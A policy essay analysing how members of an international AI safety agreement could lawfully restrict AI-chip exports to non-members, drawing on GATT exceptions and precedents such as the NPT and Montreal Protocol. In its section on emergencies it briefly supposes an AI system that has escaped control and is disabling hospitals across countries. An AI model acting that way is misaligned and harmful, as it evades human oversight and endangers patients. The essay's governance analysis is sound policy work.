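An AI safety agreement needs a way to deal with states that cheat or refuse to join. Members could stop selling them AI chips, which would give governments a reason to join and slow down those that stayed out. But a chip ban restricts trade, so members would need a legal defence for it, as the United States does for its controls on China. The national security exceptions could provide that defence, so they could help an agreement as well as hinder it.

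Few researchers have looked at the legal side of this question. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found export controls on AI chips in three of them. They asked whether such measures would work technically but did not examine legal obstacles.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that accept safeguards. A new international agency would set the safeguards and check that states follow them. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which most of the world's states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear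 weapons unless international inspectors can keep track of it.

Suppose Brazil wants 50,000 of the newest chips. It passes a law that requires risk assessments before large training runs, and it lets auditors into its data centres. Once the agency certifies that Brazil complies, companies in any member state may sell it the chips. If Brazil later shuts the auditors out, sales stop until it lets them back in.

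Belfield would build this up in stages. The first would be a registry of chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Random audits and security features built into the chips would follow. Members would not refuse chips to non-participants until the last stage.

The plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Each type of equipment covered by the nuclear supply rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The rule would leave most of the chip trade unaffected, because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and his co-authors. Concentrating the chips in fewer countries would also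 make verification easier because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, fewer governments would have to take part.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold that American rules have used. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would, by default, refuse to sell them to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use.

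The United States could probably enforce such a ban without a good legal defence, because it can block any adverse ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Other producers have less freedom. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Japan makes other essential equipment. The EU and Japan both belong to the MPIA, the substitute appeal system, as do China and Brazil. If China or Brazil stayed out of the treaty and challenged the EU's part in the ban, the case could end in a binding ruling. The treaty needs a defence that would persuade a panel, mainly to protect members like the EU and Japan.

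### Emergencies and armies

Refusing to sell chips to non-members would breach Articles I and XI of the GATT, for the same reasons as the American chip controls.

The emergency clause, Article XXI(b)(iii), would be a poor defence. Panels have looked for something close to war or a breakdown in relations, but the treaty ban would also apply to countries on good terms with members. If Switzerland refused to admit inspectors, its AI projects might be dangerous, but its relations with Japan would still be good. Members could point to the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency, which includes general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. An AI system that had escaped control and was disabling hospitals in several countries might meet that definition, but by then it would be too late to withhold the chips.

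The clause would be easier to use against a state whose AI project had already brought it close to conflict with the members. The draft superintelligence treaty allows "Protective Actions" against dangerous projects, with narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort. If governments were seriously considering bombing a data centre, a panel would surely find an emergency. But it might not find one for a member outside the conflict, such as Japan in a crisis between the United States and a non-member. Mola notes that it is unsettled whether states outside a conflict can cite that conflict to excuse their own trade restrictions, a question that arose when many governments restricted trade with Russia in 2022.

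The clause on military supplies, Article XXI(b)(ii), would help justify a ban on selling chips to a rival with a large army, because some of the chips would probably reach that army. The clause becomes less useful as the ban applies more evenly to all countries. Costa Rica, for example, has had no army since 1948, so members that refused it chips could argue only that someone might resell them to an army elsewhere. The treaty would also be meant to prevent accidents and misuse by civilians, neither of which involves supplying a military establishment.

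### A Security Council decision

The strongest defence for a ban on chip exports would be a Security Council order, because Article XXI(c) of the GATT protects measures that the UN Charter obliges a state to take. If the Council ordered all states to withhold advanced chips from countries without safeguards, the ban would be lawful under the GATT, and no panel would have to decide whether AI was dangerous enough to justify it.

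The exception for obligations under the UN Charter is the hardest to use, because it requires a binding decision by the Security Council. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members. A recommendation isn't enough, because it creates no obligation. Russia can veto any order for sanctions against itself, so the governments that restricted trade with it after 2022 have had to look for other defences.

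Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, might offer a partial answer. It requires every state to control exports that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including equipment on national control lists that could be used to design them. A government that feared AI-designed pathogens could argue that the resolution already obliges it to control advanced chips. That argument seems weak, because the resolution requires "appropriate" controls and doesn't oblige states to refuse sales to every country that rejects AI inspections.

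A new resolution would be more realistic if the United States and China had already agreed on a treaty. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so only Britain, France and Russia could still veto it. The Council could make the agreement legally binding on all other countries, though it can't help bring the two powers together.

### Protecting life and health

Article XX does not require a vote or an enemy, but a country that defended a chip ban as protecting life or health would have to show that the ban passes the article's tests of necessity and non-discrimination.

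The members would first have to show that the danger is real. A 2001 ruling would help them. In it, the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos and accepted that governments may choose how much risk to tolerate, and that they may rely on respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree. But the evidence on asbestos was much stronger than the evidence that AI could cause human extinction, so members would do better to rely on tests that show what particular models can do, such as help a novice make a pathogen.

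Members would then have to show that the ban is necessary. A complainant could propose a milder measure, such as selling it chips that report their location and limit how many can work together. At present, members could reply that such checks are unreliable. Ansari points out that today's export controls assume governments can find out who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. If engineers solve that problem, a complete ban on sales will be harder to defend as necessary.

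The rule against discrimination would affect the treaty's wording most. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make fishing boats protect sea turtles, because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries and had demanded that all of them adopt essentially its own programme. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that worked about as well, and seriously tried to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

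To meet that standard, a ban on chip sales should depend on a country's safeguards rather than on whether it has signed the treaty. If Brazil refused to join but let in independent inspectors under rules as strict as the treaty's, members should still sell it chips. Members should also be wary of exempting allies. Brazil defended its ban on imported retreaded tyres as a health measure, but it lost the case in 2007, partly because it let in the same tyres from its South American trading partners. If members kept selling chips to an ally that rejected inspections, they could lose in the same way.

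Article XX is therefore the best defence members could use without anyone's permission, but they would have to give up much of the freedom that Article XXI allows. They couldn't use the ban to hold back a rival, or ease it in return for a trade concession.

### Asking for a waiver

Members could also ask the WTO for a waiver, which suspends an obligation in exceptional circumstances. Approval requires a three-quarters vote, though in practice members almost always decide by consensus. A waiver must have an end date, and if it lasts more than a year, members review it annually. A country that loses trade because of the waiver can still bring a non-violation complaint.

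A waiver would make the ban's legal position much clearer, but the countries the ban would hurt are also WTO members. A single large country outside the treaty could block the waiver if the WTO kept to consensus, and 42 members could block it if the WTO voted. Because the treaty would need broad support before the WTO could protect it, a careful drafter would write the ban to satisfy Article XX from the start and seek a waiver or a Security Council resolution later.

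### Four earlier bans

In each of the four schemes below, governments have restricted trade with outsiders to support a common rule. No government appears to have challenged any of these schemes in a GATT or WTO case.

| Scheme | Trade measure | Legal footing | Can an outsider still trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Members may not trade ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members | Probably Article XX, though no panel has ruled | Yes, if the members find that it meets the same limits |
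| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Members may not export the more dangerous listed chemicals to non-members | Members cite their own grounds, and Türkiye cites Article XX | Only in the least dangerous group of listed chemicals, with a certificate of use |
| Nuclear supply rules (from 1970) | Members supply nuclear material and special equipment only under international inspection | Article XXI(b)(i), on fissionable materials | Yes under the NPT, if inspectors cover the material; the main suppliers ask for more |
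| Kimberley Process (2003) | Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants | WTO waiver | No |

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging example. Its negotiators consulted a GATT lawyer, who thought Article XX could cover the trade bans. They also exempted non-members that met the same limits, eleven years before the shrimp ruling showed why such an exemption matters. The bans also seem to have attracted members. South Korea exported electronics and cars made with the restricted chemicals, and the threat to those exports is a common explanation for its decision to join in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined, so no country remained outside the treaty to bring a trade complaint against the bans.

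The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how an agreement can match trade restrictions to danger. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe its three lists of chemicals. Members may send chemicals on the first list, such as sarin, only to other members, in small amounts and for a few purposes such as medical research. The second list includes thiodiglycol, which textile makers use for dyeing but can also help to make mustard gas. For three years, members could sell chemicals on this list to non-members that certified how they would use them, but they had to stop in April 2000. The third list covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, and members can still sell these to non-members that provide a certificate.

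An AI agreement could copy this arrangement. Members would keep the newest chips to themselves, sell older data-centre chips to outsiders that certified how they would use them and promised not to resell them, and leave gaming chips unrestricted. The three-year delay would also suit an AI agreement, because it would give governments time to join before the ban hurt them.

The convention's members also promise not to restrict trade with one another in chemicals meant for peaceful purposes. The same promise in an AI agreement would require the United States to drop its chip controls against China once China had joined and passed inspection. Dropping them would be a fair exchange for real safeguards, but this clause might be the hardest to get through Congress.

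The convention's legal basis is unclear. The WTO's *Türkiye #1023 (v.3)*, a record of one country's export restrictions, lists Article XX(d) as the justification rather than the more obvious Article XXI. Article XX(d) excuses measures needed to enforce domestic laws that comply with the GATT. It could help an AI agreement if a member's ban on chip exports enforced, for example, a domestic law against dangerous training. But a government can't treat the export ban itself as the law it is enforcing, because the ban breaches the GATT.

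Nuclear supply rules have the strongest legal basis because Article XXI explicitly covers fissionable materials. The 1947 drafters singled out one dangerous technology, and today's WTO members could do the same for AI chips. Hrynkiv suggests they adopt an official interpretation listing the areas where security claims are legitimate, but doubts they could agree on one.

The nuclear rules also show how exemptions weaken a scheme. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting countries that coordinate the rules, exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. The United States had pressed for the exemption as part of a wider partnership with India. A panel might overlook such favouritism in an AI agreement that relied on Article XXI, but it would be a serious problem for one that relied on Article XX.

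The Kimberley Process began in 2003 to keep diamonds that fund rebel armies out of the market. The WTO granted its waiver the same year to provide legal certainty, without deciding whether an exception would have covered the trade bans anyway. Governments still use the waiver. The WTO's *Unión Europea #229 (v.4)* (2024), the EU's entry in the same database, lists it as the justification.

The process has been much less successful at dealing with its own members. It works by consensus, and Russia is a participant. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, says the process had failed for a third year to address Russia's war in Ukraine. The EU and the other G7 countries banned Russian diamonds outside the process. The waiver doesn't cover that ban, because Russia belongs to the scheme, so they would need Article XXI to defend it. *Kimberley Process fails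 to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds* (Parker, 2025) reports that a few participants blocked a wider reform a year later. An AI agreement that needed American and Chinese consent for every decision could have the same trouble if either country cheated.

The lack of lawsuits does not show that all these bans were legal, because most countries joined the schemes and the trade at stake was usually small. AI chips, by contrast, are worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the countries outside an AI agreement might be large enough to sue.

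### A safety club or a cartel?

The agreement may look like a cartel to a country that can't buy chips. The companies that matter are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and their governments would have great influence over who could buy. Belfield expects complaints about an unfair hierarchy, perhaps from large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The draft superintelligence treaty would resemble a cartel more closely, because its executive council could limit the world's annual output of AI chips. The limit is meant to stop states from building up a stock they could use after leaving the treaty, but cartels also limit output, and doing so would probably raise the price of every chip sold.

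The best reply is that a safety club would sell to any country that accepted inspections. The members could make this more believable by publishing the safeguards, letting the agency decide who meets them, and letting rejected countries appeal. If they did limit output, they could reserve part of it for poorer members.

China would be harder to persuade. In 2022 the United States did not offer China chips in return for safety inspections, and Chinese companies still cannot obtain Blackwell chips by admitting safety auditors. China could reasonably suspect that a safety club was the old ban under a new name.

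Belfield replies that the current controls close off access, while his agreement would give China a way to regain it. The design does offer that, but he expects the agency to start without China because of the two countries' rivalry, China's objections to the controls and Western fears of spying. An offer that China can't yet accept won't do much to reassure it. The agreement would be more convincing if China helped to write the safeguards and knew from the start which chips it would get for meeting them.

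China's WTO complaint suggests that it might accept controls it had agreed to. Jaffe reports that China contrasted the roughly 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 covered by international agreements and resolutions, including the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. China objected to the controls that went beyond what was internationally agreed. It would have little basis for the same objection to a list of AI chips that it had helped to draw up.

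The NPT comparison also raises a question of fairness, because states without nuclear weapons got something in return for their restraint. Article IV of the NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, those five still have nuclear weapons, and many other members regard the bargain as broken.

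Belfield's agency would similarly promote access to AI as well as check safeguards. But he also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most powerful models. If they did that while other countries had to ask for chips, they would repeat the inequality that critics of the NPT most resent. The draft superintelligence treaty is fairer in this respect, because its limits on training would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else.

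Access to chips also has to be valuable enough to make restraint worthwhile. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. By November 2026, China was holding up H200 imports, partly to help its domestic chipmakers. Belfield also acknowledged that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute, which seems to be happening, judging by Anthropic's recent figures. Access to chips is still a useful incentive, especially for countries with no chip industry, but it gives the members less influence over China each year. An agreement reached in the 2030s may have to offer something else.

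### Writing a narrower exit

The members would also want their own security exception. They could make it much narrower than Article XXI by allowing a state to suspend only part of the agreement, for a short time, if it explains why and lets others check.

Suppose country A learns that a non-member is secretly training a dangerous model. A wants to train a more powerful model of its own for cyber defence, but this would exceed the agreement's cap.

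Country A would first have to give notice. Hrynkiv proposes borrowing from the WTO's agreements on technical standards and food safety, under which governments normally announce a new rule in advance. If a danger is urgent, they can act first and notify other governments afterwards. The AI agreement could allow A two days to notify the agency in an emergency and require a month's notice otherwise.

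The notice would have to give reasons, and citing "essential security interests" would not be enough. A would name the event that alarmed it, the rule it wanted to suspend and the number of chips it planned to use. Hrynkiv warns that the agreement on technical standards contains its own version of Article XXI(a), the right to withhold information, and that this could weaken the duty to notify. An AI agreement should leave that clause out.

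A would still have secrets to protect, such as the name of the spy who found the foreign project. A small group of reviewers with security clearance could read the intelligence in a guarded room in A's capital and publish only whether it supported the claim. If A refused to let them see enough, its permission would lapse. This arrangement would be adapted from the "managed access" that chemical weapons inspectors use. Forged evidence or a selective file might still fool the reviewers, but they could question A about what it showed them.

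The time limit on an exit should be short. When a WTO member protects an industry against a surge of imports, it can keep the protection for four years and extend it to eight. A large training run can take about 100 days, so even a six-month exit would leave time for one. The agreement could end the exit after 30 days unless the other members voted to renew it, and inspectors could stay in the data centre throughout.

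Compensation is harder to design because money won't undo a military lead. The members could measure it in compute instead. If A ran 20,000 chips above the cap for 30 days, it would then have to leave 20,000 chips switched off for 30 days. It would also have to lock the new model's weights away under joint supervision. Switching off the chips would discourage false alarms, but only control of the weights would stop A from keeping its advantage.

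Outsiders might deserve compensation too. An American government memorandum, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1995), concluded that import bans on companies that broke security export controls would comply with the GATT, but that another country might still claim compensation for its lost trade. If members of an AI agreement refused to sell chips to a country, they could offer it supervised access to chips in their own data centres, so that its hospitals and universities didn't suffer for its government's decision.

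### Leaving altogether

The NPT has no temporary exit of this kind. Article X gives members only a right to withdraw, much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A withdrawing member must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a notice period can achieve. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but the sanctions didn't make it give up its weapons.

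The NPT requires three months' notice to withdraw, which is about as long as a large training run. An AI agreement with the same notice period would give a departing state time to train a dangerous model before the others could respond. The draft superintelligence treaty therefore requires a year's notice. During that year the state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines, or destroy them under supervision.

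A government determined to leave might refuse to do this. The commentary on the draft suggests precautions members could take in advance. The United States and China could each install switches capable of permanently disabling the other's chips, or members could keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them if the owner withdrew. Both ideas would make leaving much harder, but they would give a foreign government power over computers that a country's banks and hospitals may depend on. Few governments would accept that today. A more modest rule would stop chip deliveries on the day a state gave notice and keep inspectors in its data centres until the notice expired.
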